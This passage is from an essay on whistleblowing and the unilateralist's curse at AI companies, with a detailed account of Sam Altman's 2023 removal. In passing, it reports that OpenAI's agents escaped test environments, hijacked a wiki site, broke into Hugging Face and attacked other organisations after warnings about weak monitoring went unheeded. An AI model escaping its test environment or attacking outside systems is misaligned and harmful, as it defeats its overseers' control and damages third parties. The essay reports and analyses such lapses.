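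Ceva and Bocchiola answered both accounts in 2020 by treating whistleblowing as part of how an organisation corrects itself. As Jing summarises their view in *Speaking Truth to Power?*, each person's role depends on others doing theirs properly, so one person's wrongdoing threatens the working of the whole organisation. Reporting it is often just part of the job, as it is for an internal investigator. This fits a safety researcher well at first, because her employer hired her to find dangers and she would be failing in her role if she kept them to herself. Jing objects that the view assumes a transparent organisation in which wrongdoing is occasional, whereas some organisations are secretive and do wrong systematically. The researcher faces a related difficulty if the company's central plan alarms her, because the company's procedures may work exactly as intended and still approve the model.

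The best support for her going public comes from *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (Delmas 2015), which is about the secrets of democratic states. Delmas allows unlawful disclosure if three conditions are met. The state must be hiding serious wrongdoing, or policies that the public ought to know about and debate. The whistleblower should generally have tried lawful routes first, unless they would be useless. And she must take serious precautions against harm, by editing the material and choosing its recipients carefully. The first condition does not require anyone to have broken the law. A plan that puts the whole public at risk is plausibly something the public ought to debate, and a company's secrets lack the democratic authority that Delmas thinks state secrets normally have.

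Delmas considers the objection that individuals should not decide what the public ought to know. She replies that past disclosures responded to failings that hardly anyone disputed, and that the danger from deluded whistleblowers is "next to null" if they meet her other two conditions. That is too confident for AI, because experts disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. Five researchers could each sincerely believe they had met all three conditions, even if only one of them wanted to publish. Editing a disclosure limits the damage from dangerous details, but it doesn't correct a mistaken forecast.

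None of these accounts gives the researcher much reason to keep her evidence from a competent regulator. She shouldn't need *Challenger*-style proof to report it, because part of a regulator's job is to investigate what a whistleblower cannot prove. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) discusses a legal test under which a whistleblower must point to a "substantial and specific danger", and notes how hard that is when nobody can say what form an AI catastrophe would take or when it would come. It describes a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. That standard would suit a confidential report better than a newspaper story, because a reasonable belief can still be wrong.

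### How often whistleblowers are right

Nobody has a good general figure for the share of whistleblowers who are right. The best-known studies concern corporate fraud and measure something else. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and traced who had exposed each one. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. This suggests that insiders find things that official monitors miss. But the sample includes only frauds that came to light, so it omits false accusations that went nowhere and frauds that nobody discovered.

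Two later studies looked at what happens after people report. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used records from a large provider of internal reporting systems and found that companies with more internal reports later had fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines. Andrew Call and co-authors found that US enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation ended faster and brought larger penalties and longer prison sentences when whistleblowers were involved. Neither study proves that the reports caused these outcomes, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits, and serious frauds may attract more whistleblowers.

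Beri and Baker studied fewer cases in more detail, with AI in mind. They drew 30 at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia, and used interviews and press reports to fill in 58 data fields for each. The cases ran from 1978 to 2020 and covered 15 industries. At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, though at least a third also seemed to hold a grudge. Half made their first report inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last one outside it. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation, and whistleblowing damaged the careers of 43% to 57%, which supports Davis's point about the harm whistleblowers suffer.

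Beri and Baker's sample can't show how often whistleblowers are right, because they included only famous cases and, as they put it, only successful tips. The SEC's figures don't show it either. The agency made awards to 47 whistleblowers in the year it received nearly 25,000 tips, a ratio of about 0.2%, but awards usually follow tips from earlier years, and an accurate tip may never lead to a penalty. The ratio does show that a regulator must expect to read many tips for each one that earns an award.

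Fraud also leaves evidence, such as accounts, emails or inspection records, that an investigator can compare with a whistleblower's claims. In Beri and Baker's sample, at least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing, and in 80% of cases it was still going on. The AI researcher, by contrast, is forecasting something that has not happened, and the company may have shown her all the evidence it has.

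David Lochridge, one of the 30, was closer to her position than most. In 2018 he warned that OceanGate's *Titan* submersible was unsafe. The company fired him, and he complained to the federal workplace-safety regulator, but *Titan* kept diving until it imploded in 2023, killing five people. His tip can be called successful only in that events proved him right. His case still differed from hers, because engineers could have scanned the hull for flaws, whereas no test of a current AI model can establish what its successor will do.

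One outcome is also weak evidence of whether a forecast was sound. If a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% and is right, nothing will go wrong nineteen times in twenty. Judging such warnings would take a long record of similar ones and their outcomes. No such record exists for AI catastrophes, and nobody should want to build one by waiting for them to happen. But investigators can check the present facts behind her forecast: whether the company ran a test, what the result was, who saw it, and whether the company then followed its own safety policy. These parts of her warning most resemble a fraud report, and a regulator can settle them without agreeing with her about the future.

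## How deference norms can silence dissent

A regulator can check whether a company ran a safety test only if somebody reports the matter. An employee who follows a deference norm may decide that her colleagues' silence outweighs her own worry, and so report nothing. Bostrom and colleagues wrote their principle of conformity for people who all want the common good and can talk freely to one another. The case against asking AI insiders to defer is that often neither condition holds for them, and that the company asking them to defer has a stake in what they decide.

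### Who belongs to the group

Whether an employee should defer to the group's judgement depends partly on who is in the group. Managers at an AI company choose its staff, and much of the staff's wealth is in shares that could lose value if a launch is delayed. Most of the people a catastrophe would harm work elsewhere, and the group does not count their estimates. Colleagues who agree may therefore also have the same interests. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes a similar point about the Pentagon Papers: most of the people who chose not to leak them had taken part in the conduct that the papers revealed, so their restraint was poor evidence of what was good for the public.

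The best reply is that the public lacks the evidence. Someone who has never seen a test result can't say whether it is alarming, and adding a thousand uninformed opinions to five informed ones would not improve the average. Hiring also doesn't always select for agreement. In mid-2024 OpenAI hired a group of people from Meta who hoped to change technology companies from the inside, according to *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Mint. The commenter on the Pentagon Papers also thought that the curse applied more strongly within effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, because a shared idea of the common good draws most people to it. The same may be true of a team of safety researchers.

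This reply supports consulting people who understand the evidence, but they don't have to be colleagues. An outside evaluator or a regulator's technical staff may have the expertise without owning shares in the company.

### Launches and objections

Companies and funders seldom describe their own large decisions as unilateral. In *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism*, Sempere (2024) accused the movement's leaders of using worries about risk "to constrain the rank and file in a hypocritical way". He wrote that someone with a bold and risky idea has to beware of the unilateralist's curse and build consensus, but that when Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million, people treated the grant as an exercise of good judgement.

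There is a good answer to the grant example. If only one person can take a step, she can't learn anything from other people's restraint and should go by her own estimate. The funder was close to that position, because hardly any other donor had both the money and the interest to make such a grant. But many people could start a protest group with inflammatory tactics, and someone tempted to do so should wonder why others haven't.

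AI companies can't use this answer, because several of them can build similar models. A chief executive preparing a launch should ask why capable rivals have held back, just as the employee with the document asks why her colleagues have. If he expects his staff to reason this way but doesn't do so himself, the norm restrains only his critics.

He can also point out that he has the formal authority to launch and that his company reviews each model first. Such reviews do sometimes stop a launch. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised, according to a New York Times article that DT Next also ran as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. The researchers' objections had an effect, but only after OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations.

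### The employer as referee

A company that decides when its staff should defer has its own reasons to prefer silence, since a bad test result can delay a product, attract an investigation or lower the share price. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, writes that OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, and disclosed this only after independent researchers revealed it. An employee who trusted her managers to decide when to disclose the incident would have stayed silent during those months. The company has since conceded that it needs clearer standards for disclosing such incidents.

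Two cases at OpenAI bear on how the company treats objections. In the first, Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president whose team wrote the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products, told colleagues that she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. She feared it would harm users. She also thought that the company's measures against child-exploitation content were too weak, and that it could not reliably keep adult material from teenagers.

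OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence and before the planned launch. According to Mint, the company told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". A spokeswoman said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work.

The public facts do not settle which account is right. The timing invites suspicion, but other employees and members of OpenAI's advisory council on well-being also objected to adult mode, so opposition to the launch alone doesn't explain why she in particular lost her job. Her colleagues may know no more than the public does, and some may decide that objecting is unsafe. This is a chilling effect, in which people who were not punished themselves stay silent after seeing what happened to someone who spoke. Even a dismissal with a proper cause can have this effect.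 Three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired that autumn for mishandling sensitive information predicted that their own dismissals would have it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

Nobody reported a punishment in the second case. The New York Times article of 29 September 2026 described emails that two OpenAI employees had sent to senior executives months before the company's agents escaped their test environments. The employees worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no new security measures. Its agents later broke into Hugging Face and attacked other organisations. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took all security concerns seriously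 and had internal channels for reporting them.

NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites five people who said that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT came out in 2022. In 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about the danger of Chinese infiltration, titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and shared it with some directors after an outsider had hacked the company. After raising such concerns, several staff believed that their managers cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools.

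The two employees acted in line with a deference norm by giving their evidence to the people in charge and letting them decide. The public learned of the warnings only after the attacks, when staff spoke to reporters without permission. The warnings are easy to overrate in hindsight, because staff at a large company raise many concerns and newspapers seldom go back to those that came to nothing. It is also uncertain whether better monitoring would have stopped the agents.

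The best argument for the employer is that confidentiality protects more than its reputation. The staff who complained about security support this argument, because they thought OpenAI was too open. Anyone with access to its main code repository could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work, although the company says it keeps its model weights and much of its most sensitive work elsewhere. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. These problems give a company good reason to limit what staff can see and share, and they justify rules about handling files. But an employer that benefits from silence is still a poor judge of whether a particular warning should be passed on.

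### What silence leaves out

Deferring to a group makes sense if the group can use what all its members know. An employee who defers by saying nothing withholds her evidence. A manager deciding whether to delay a release would judge better after hearing from five employees than from one, just as the regulator did in the earlier example. If four of them keep quiet, he loses that advantage, and he may not notice because their silence looks much like agreement.

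Another commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* drew on Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting. If forecasters who don't usually agree reach the same answer, one should be more confident in it than any of them is. This works only if they have thought for themselves, and the commenter feared that people worried about the curse would discourage independent thinking.

Bostrom and colleagues leave people free to argue, which for most actions answers the objection that deference silences dissent. A scientist can argue for publishing a dangerous result without publishing it. But a whistleblower acts by speaking, so a norm against acting alone can easily become a norm against speaking.

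A stronger reply is that other people's silence can be good evidence against acting, provided that anyone with a favourable impression would have acted. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies this reasoning to people who could each write a paper that may do harm. Colleagues' silence was good evidence for the employee who saw a green light, but it became much weaker evidence once fear was keeping them quiet.

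### The price of speaking

Someone who speaks out may lose her job, her shares and her prospects in the industry. Beri and Baker found that retaliation was common among the whistleblowers they studied. Fear of these losses already deters people with weak convictions from acting, which is the correction that the unilateralist's curse requires. A deference norm adds to that deterrent, so people need even stronger convictions before they act.

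Suppose that fear of dismissal leads each of the five employees to publish the document only if she estimates its value at more than 2, instead of more than 0. A harmful document, worth −1, would be published only 0.7% of the time. But a beneficial one, worth +1, would stay secret 42.2% of the time, because an employee will publish it only if she overestimates its value by more than 1.

| Who can publish, and when | Someone publishes a document worth −1 | Nobody publishes a document worth +1 |
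| --- | --- | --- |
| Any of five, if estimate is above 0 | 57.8% | under 0.1% |
| Any of five, if estimate is above 0.83 | 15.9% | 1.5% |
| Any of five, if estimate is above 2 | 0.7% | 42.2% |
| Any of five, if estimate is above 2.83 | under 0.1% | 84.1% |
| Only all five together, each if her estimate is above 0 | under 0.1% | 57.8% |

A bar of 0.83 brought the risk of mistaken publication back to that of a single employee, but fear alone has already raised the bar to 2. If the employees also add 0.83 to correct for the unilateralist's curse, they will keep 84% of beneficial documents secret. Requiring all five to agree keeps 58% secret.

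If harmful and beneficial documents are equally common, frightened employees make the wrong decision 21% of the time, compared with 29% for employees with no restraint (a bar of 0) and 9% for those with a bar of 0.83. Frightened employees would do better than those with a bar of 0.83 only if harmful documents were more than about 2.7 times as common as beneficial ones.

The damage also depends on how many people know. With twenty frightened employees, a document whose release would be beneficial stays secret only 3% of the time, and one whose release would be harmful gets out 3% of the time. With a single frightened employee, the beneficial document stays secret 84% of the time. Fear therefore harms the public most when a company limits knowledge of a danger to a few people, as it might with an unreleased model.

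However, a high personal risk selects for determination, and determined people may be wrong or hold a grudge. The risk also varies: an employee who has already sold her shares, or has another job waiting, risks much less than a colleague whose visa depends on the company. Suppose that one of the five has nothing to fear and keeps a bar of 0, while the other four keep a bar of 2. The harmful document then gets out 16% of the time and the beneficial one stays secret 8% of the time. The beneficial document's odds are much better, but the outcome now depends almost entirely on the judgement of one employee, who has this influence because of her finances. An insider with little to lose should still allow for the curse, while one who could lose nearly everything has probably already allowed for it more than she should.

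### Have lone dissenters done more good than harm?

David Hornbein made the historical case for acting alone in 2020, in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. Besides Ellsberg, he cites four people:

- Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a warning of American missiles was false
- Oskar Schindler, the industrialist who protected Jewish workers from the Nazis
- Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands before delivering babies
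- Harriet Tubman, who escaped from slavery and led others to freedom

He also notes that the 2013 version of the paper on the curse admitted that, under its principle, Galileo might have had to obey the Church and stop promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun. The 2016 version leaves Galileo out but still concedes that, judged by past experience, it is "not at all clear" that universal conformity would have done more good than harm. It suggests the curse may even have benefited humanity by offsetting other forces that held people back.

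Hornbein thinks those forces are as strong as ever. People conform by reflex, they are loyal to their friends, institutions punish dissenters, and better ways of doing things are hard to find. He argues that in most fields, a general principle of conformity would only slow progress further. He thinks people already understand the danger where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, and that they should argue about the specific harm instead of appealing to a general rule.

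Historians are more likely to remember dissenters who turned out to be right. Suppose that 1,000 people defy their colleagues and 100 of them are right. If historians remember half of those who were right and 1% of those who were wrong, they will remember 50 who were right and 9 who were wrong. About 85% of the famous dissenters will then have been right, although 90% of all dissenters were wrong. Thomas Austin is an exception. People remember his mistake of releasing rabbits in Australia because the rabbits are still there.

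But the record may also leave out people who saw a danger, deferred to their colleagues and proved to be right. Nobody can count them, so the biased sample weakens Hornbein's evidence but does not show that dissent usually does harm.

Several of his examples would be poor tests of the curse even if the sample were fair. Tubman and Schindler opposed people who were doing great evil, not well-meaning colleagues who disagreed with them about an uncertain estimate. Petrov was the officer on duty and had to make a judgement either way. Semmelweis comes closest, because the doctors who rejected his advice also wanted their patients to live. He had figures showing that fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands, and his colleagues could have checked them. An AI insider resembles him more if their warning rests on a test that others can repeat than if it rests on a forecast.

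One reader replied to Hornbein that the curse is good "until it suddenly isn't", since a new technology might end human history in a way that no earlier invention could. Another answered that people in every age could have said the same. The first reader has the better argument, at least for steps that nobody can reverse, because the benefits of past dissent came in a world that survived its mistakes. This is a reason for caution about releasing a dangerous model or a method for misusing one, but it has little bearing on a confidential warning.

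### The curse in arguments about protest

There are few public examples of people in AI safety using the unilateralist's curse to silence critics, and there should be many if they did so regularly. Hornbein wrote that members of his online community sometimes mention the curse when they want to stop someone from doing something that might cause harm, but he named no instance. Sempere complains about a general attitude among leaders.

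The clearest case is an exchange on a forum for effective altruists. Alistair asked why nobody was using direct action to pause AI development, and listed climate movement tactics ranging from pickets to sabotage. A commenter replied that this might be a case of the unilateralist's curse. If many people considered blockading OpenAI's offices, most might conclude that it would turn the company's engineers against safety work or make the whole cause look crazy, but a small minority could disagree and go ahead anyway. The commenter advised anyone in that position to coordinate with a larger group and listen to others' arguments.

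This is a fair use of the idea, because many people could organise a blockade and all of them would bear the damage to the movement's reputation. When Alistair asked whether the same applied to protests against fossil-fuel companies, the commenter said it applied less, because experts broadly agree about carbon dioxide and one more protest would do little to define a movement that has already held so many. But a norm of waiting for broad agreement is hardest on people who raise a danger early, when their warning could be most useful.

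The exchange did not silence anyone, and the curse may not be the main reason for such reluctance. AI safety campaigners have mostly worked behind the scenes, which Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game", and people who rely on good relations with companies have other reasons to dislike blockades. The movement is also not always hostile to criticism. In *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA*, the blogger behind *Ineffective Altruism* said that effective altruists regularly invited him to speak and read his criticisms closely, although he had at times been frightened. None of this evidence comes from inside an AI company, where managers who want to keep staff quiet can rely on contracts and do not need a philosophical argument.

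### Telling a fair norm from a gag

Some deference is reasonable, so an insider needs a way to tell whether a particular norm deserves her respect. A fair one has three features:

1. It binds launches as well as objections.
2. It names the people whom she should consult.
3. It leaves her a route outside the company.

OpenAI already asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider how their colleagues reached it. To meet the first condition, a company would have to ask the same of its executives. Before a launch, they would write down the strongest objections from staff, explain why those objections did not prevail, and consider why competitors might have declined to release a similar model. The two employees who wrote to OpenAI's executives about monitoring got an answer about the schedule, when a fair norm would have required an answer about monitoring.

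Unless the company names the people an employee must consult, a manager can always say that she hasn't consulted widely enough. Each extra person whose agreement she needs could wrongly refuse, so an instruction to "build consensus" without naming anyone can amount to a ban. A majority vote among five named people would wrongly block her far less often. At least one of the five should hold no shares in the company, and all of them should have to answer by a fixed date. Official channels can also fail, and most people with a warning have no friends at the company who can help. According to DT Next, the security researcher Patrick Wardle reported a serious flaw in ChatGPT to OpenAI's official programme, but his report went nowhere until he wrote directly to the head of security and to friends at the company.

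The third condition matters most when the first two fail. OpenAI's staff are free to go to a regulator, which on paper is enough. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy institute LawAI, who knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups and doubted that there should be one. A company can reasonably forbid staff to send its files to an organisation of their choosing, as long as a competent body outside its control will hear their concerns.

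A norm could have all three features on paper and still silence people who expect to lose their jobs for speaking up. Even partly reducing that fear would help a lot. If the five employees' bar for publishing fell from 2 to 1, they would keep a beneficial document secret 3% of the time instead of 42%. They would also publish a harmful one 11% of the time instead of 0.7%, which is a good reason for the outside route to lead to a regulator that can keep documents confidential.

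## The removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

In 2023, senior people at OpenAI who distrusted Sam Altman could take their complaints to the board, which had the power to dismiss him. Four of its six directors dismissed him on Friday 17 November. Within five days, nearly all the staff had threatened to resign, Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors had lost their seats.

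### The board and its duty

The non-profit board that controlled OpenAI's business had a duty to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not to investors. OpenAI (2023) said when it announced the dismissal that most directors were independent and that those directors held no equity. The independent directors therefore had less financial reason than employees to keep quiet, and less to lose if the company collapsed.

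The board had six members. Three were co-founders: Altman; Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Under the bylaws, a majority of four could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting, as long as they agreed in writing. Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote themselves out, so the other four all had to agree.

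Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He testified under oath on 1 October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and selected pages are online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He said removing Altman had not been feasible until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That became the case after three directors left in quick succession: Reid Hoffman and Shivon Zilis, both venture capitalists, and Will Hurd, a former congressman.

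### What the directors knew

Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner testified that one starting point for the removal was Sutskever's decision to confide his concerns. After he talked to the three independent directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots, a request he thought had most likely come from D'Angelo. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman. He told the lawyers that he had wanted the directors to know these things and that he thought they should dismiss Altman.

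Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. They included her review of Altman and text messages between Altman and Brockman. Toner later said that two executives had told the board of "psychological abuse" by Altman and had supplied documents to show that he lied and manipulated people.

The directors also had complaints about how Altman dealt with them. In a May 2024 interview covered by Hetzner (2024), *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Zilis supported part of this at the 2026 trial, testifying that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any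 communication to the board. She is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but her account matches that of Toner, who has no such ties.

Sutskever sent his memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he worried it might leak. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner said many employees feared retaliation if they didn't support Altman. If the directors were right about Altman, an open inquiry might have ended before it found anything.

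But secrecy also left much of the evidence untested. Sutskever wrote that the startup incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another executive, and he never asked Lightcap about it. He also repeated her claim that Brockman had "essentially" been dismissed from a previous job, and never asked Brockman. When a lawyer for OpenAI asked him why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him.

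One of these gaps concerned safety. The memo accused Altman of lying to Murati about what a colleague, Jason Kwon, thought about the Deployment Safety Board, a panel that reviewed models before release. The dispute involved GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to, although at the time he thought he knew. He now believes that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". The memo suggested several people for the directors to interview, but Sutskever didn't know whether the directors had interviewed them.

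None of this shows that the accusations were false. Sutskever said he had learned no facts that changed his view, and in 2026 Murati gave much of the same account under oath. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), she said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was at times deceptive with her and others. First-hand testimony therefore supports the directors' main charge, though several of the details they read in November 2023 lacked such support at the time. Because so much of the memo came from Murati alone, agreement among its readers added little evidence beyond her word.

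Some of the accusers also had quarrels with Altman. He had reduced Sutskever's role in October 2023 and, according to the memo, had told Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. That same month Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled it, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever thought the article close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. A month later he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman.

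### Five days in November

The directors told Altman of his removal on a video call at about noon on 17 November, with no more than a few minutes' notice. In a public statement, they accused him of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which they said had hindered their work, but they gave no examples. Axios reported at the time that Microsoft, which had committed $10 billion in cash and computing credits to OpenAI, learned of the removal about a minute before the public did. Other investors had no advance notice.

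The directors named Murati interim chief executive. They removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to keep his job at the company. He resigned within hours, as did Pachocki and two other researchers. Murati did not act as the directors had hoped either. She had given Sutskever much of his evidence about Altman, which the directors used in their decision, but she testified that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the board for a fuller justification. In her words, OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart".

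By Saturday the directors were discussing Altman's return. The Verge reported that they had agreed in principle to resign but then missed the deadline. That weekend they also considered a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, two of Anthropic's founders. He recalled being "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more favourable, Toner most of all. He did not know which side had approached the other first. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

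OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied in effect that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. This was a defensible reading of the board's duty, since a non-profit that exists to protect humanity from a dangerous technology might do better to close than to build it. But the directors had not described any danger that would justify closing, and Sutskever himself thought that destroying the company at that moment was "definitely" not consistent with the mission.

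On Sunday Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch, as the second interim chief executive in three days. Two other candidates had reportedly declined. Dozens of employees then announced they were leaving, and on Monday 20 November Microsoft hired Altman, Brockman and several colleagues to lead a new research team.

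### The staff letter

The same day, employees threatened in a letter to resign unless the board did. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees (97%) signed it, slightly more than the 95% that Transformer gives. The letter had no legal force, and the four directors who had voted to remove Altman still had the authority to keep Shear. But OpenAI could hardly operate with the remaining 25 or so people, so on the night of 21 November the two sides agreed on terms for Altman's return.

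Microsoft made the OpenAI employees' threat to leave credible by offering them jobs, so they could leave together without giving up their salaries or their work. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, offered to match their pay. Within three days of his dismissal, Altman had a new employer willing to hire all the staff, though the directors may have expected him to lose his influence over them.

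Employees who hoped to sell shares also had a strong financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of his honesty. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of OpenAI shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale at risk. Some other investors considered writing their stakes down to zero. Thrive went ahead with the purchase after Altman returned.

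Many employees were also loyal to Altman. Several had replied to one of his Twitter posts with a heart to signal that they were ready to leave. Others may have signed the letter out of fear, if Toner is right that people expected retaliation for failing to support him. The board had also given employees no explanation beyond a charge of poor candour, and the company many of them had spent years building seemed about to collapse. The signatures don't show which of these reasons mattered most. Each signature also made it harder for the remaining employees to picture a company worth staying at, so the 745 signatures weren't independent judgements.

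Sutskever also signed the letter, though he had written days earlier that Altman was a persistent liar. He publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. At the trial he said he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and denied that he had been worried about losing his equity. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way" about the dismissal. His case shows that someone could sign the letter without believing the directors had been wrong about Altman.

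### Was safety the reason?

Toner's and Sutskever's explanations under oath concern Altman's conduct, though many people assumed at first that the directors had discovered something dangerous. Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about an advance in mathematical reasoning, called Q*, shortly before the dismissal. Accounts of the advance came from unnamed sources, and the system could reportedly solve primary-school maths problems.

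Shear denied that the board had removed Altman over a disagreement about safety. He had reason to ask, since he was taking the job, but he arrived two days after the vote and knew the directors' reasons only second-hand. An internal memo that Axios obtained also ruled out "malfeasance". Toner, who voted on the removal, testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight.

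Even so, safety was among the subjects on which the directors thought Altman had been less than candid. Toner complained of inaccurate information about safety processes, and the memo dealt with the panel that reviewed new models. In April 2026 The New Yorker described a dossier of about 70 pages in which Sutskever and others accused Altman of misrepresenting facts to executives and the board, particularly on safety. A board with a duty to humanity cannot do its job if its chief executive misleads it about safety, even if no model is dangerous yet. The evidence supports the conclusion that the directors acted because they no longer trusted Altman to let them oversee the company, but not that they acted to stop a particular model or slow its development.

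Other explanations may also be partly true. The Washington Post reported that complaints of abusive behaviour were a major factor, which fits what Toner said about the two executives. Some reporters pointed to disputes over how fast OpenAI was turning its research into products. Altman had also been seeking billions of dollars from Middle Eastern funds for an AI chip venture, and Sutskever and his allies objected to his use of OpenAI's name. These disputes were only partly about safety, and the directors' statement mentioned none of them.

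The later testimony came from a hostile lawsuit, which affects how far to trust it. Musk, who owned a competing AI company, accused Altman of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) recounts how Musk's lawyers used statements by Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. They chose the most damaging statements, and OpenAI's lawyers looked for weaknesses in the same evidence. Sutskever's criticism of Altman carries some extra weight because it went against his own interests. He still had a stake in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees.

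Altman rejected the charge. When Musk's lawyer began cross-examination by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman answered, "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He acknowledged that people he had done business with had called him deceptive. It is still disputed whether he deliberately misled the board and his colleagues, or whether they mistook inconsistent and secretive management for lying. Sutskever's example of a lie, that Altman told him and Pachocki conflicting things about who would run what, could support either reading.

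### What changed afterwards

Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board under the deal, while D'Angelo stayed and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman. The economist Lawrence Summers took the third seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs without board seats, but Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, along with three new directors, after a law firm's review found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI that year and founded their own AI companies. In October 2025 OpenAI finished converting its business into a public benefit corporation. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the right to appoint the corporation's directors. In 2026 the foundation owned 22.5% of the shares, Microsoft owned 23.3%, and employees and other investors owned 54.2%. Musk asked the court to undo the conversion and remove Altman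 and Brockman from their posts, but in May 2026 the judge accepted an advisory jury's verdict for Altman and dismissed the claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. The case was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, so the verdict did not settle whether the four directors had been right to dismiss Altman.

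## When a board with formal authority still acts unilaterally

The four directors who dismissed Altman had enough votes under OpenAI's bylaws, so they had the right to decide. But the unilateralist's curse depends on whether they relied on anything more than their own private judgement. Bostrom and colleagues derive the curse from cases in which each person acts on "her own personal judgment", without any premise about permission. They apply it to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, who have an undisputed legal right to veto.

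Formal authority affects the curse indirectly, by limiting how many people can act. Many employees might be able to leak a document, but in November 2023 only the board could dismiss OpenAI's chief executive. Over several years, the situation was closer to one in which many people could each act alone, because a board can return to the question as its members change, and it needs a majority only once. If a board has a 15.9% chance of approving a harmful dismissal each time it considers the matter afresh, it has about a 50% chance of approving it at least once in four attempts. The true risk would be lower, since directors carry their opinions from one meeting to the next. But Sutskever waited at least a year for a board on which he could find the votes.

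### A judge, a central bank, a shareholder and a depleted board

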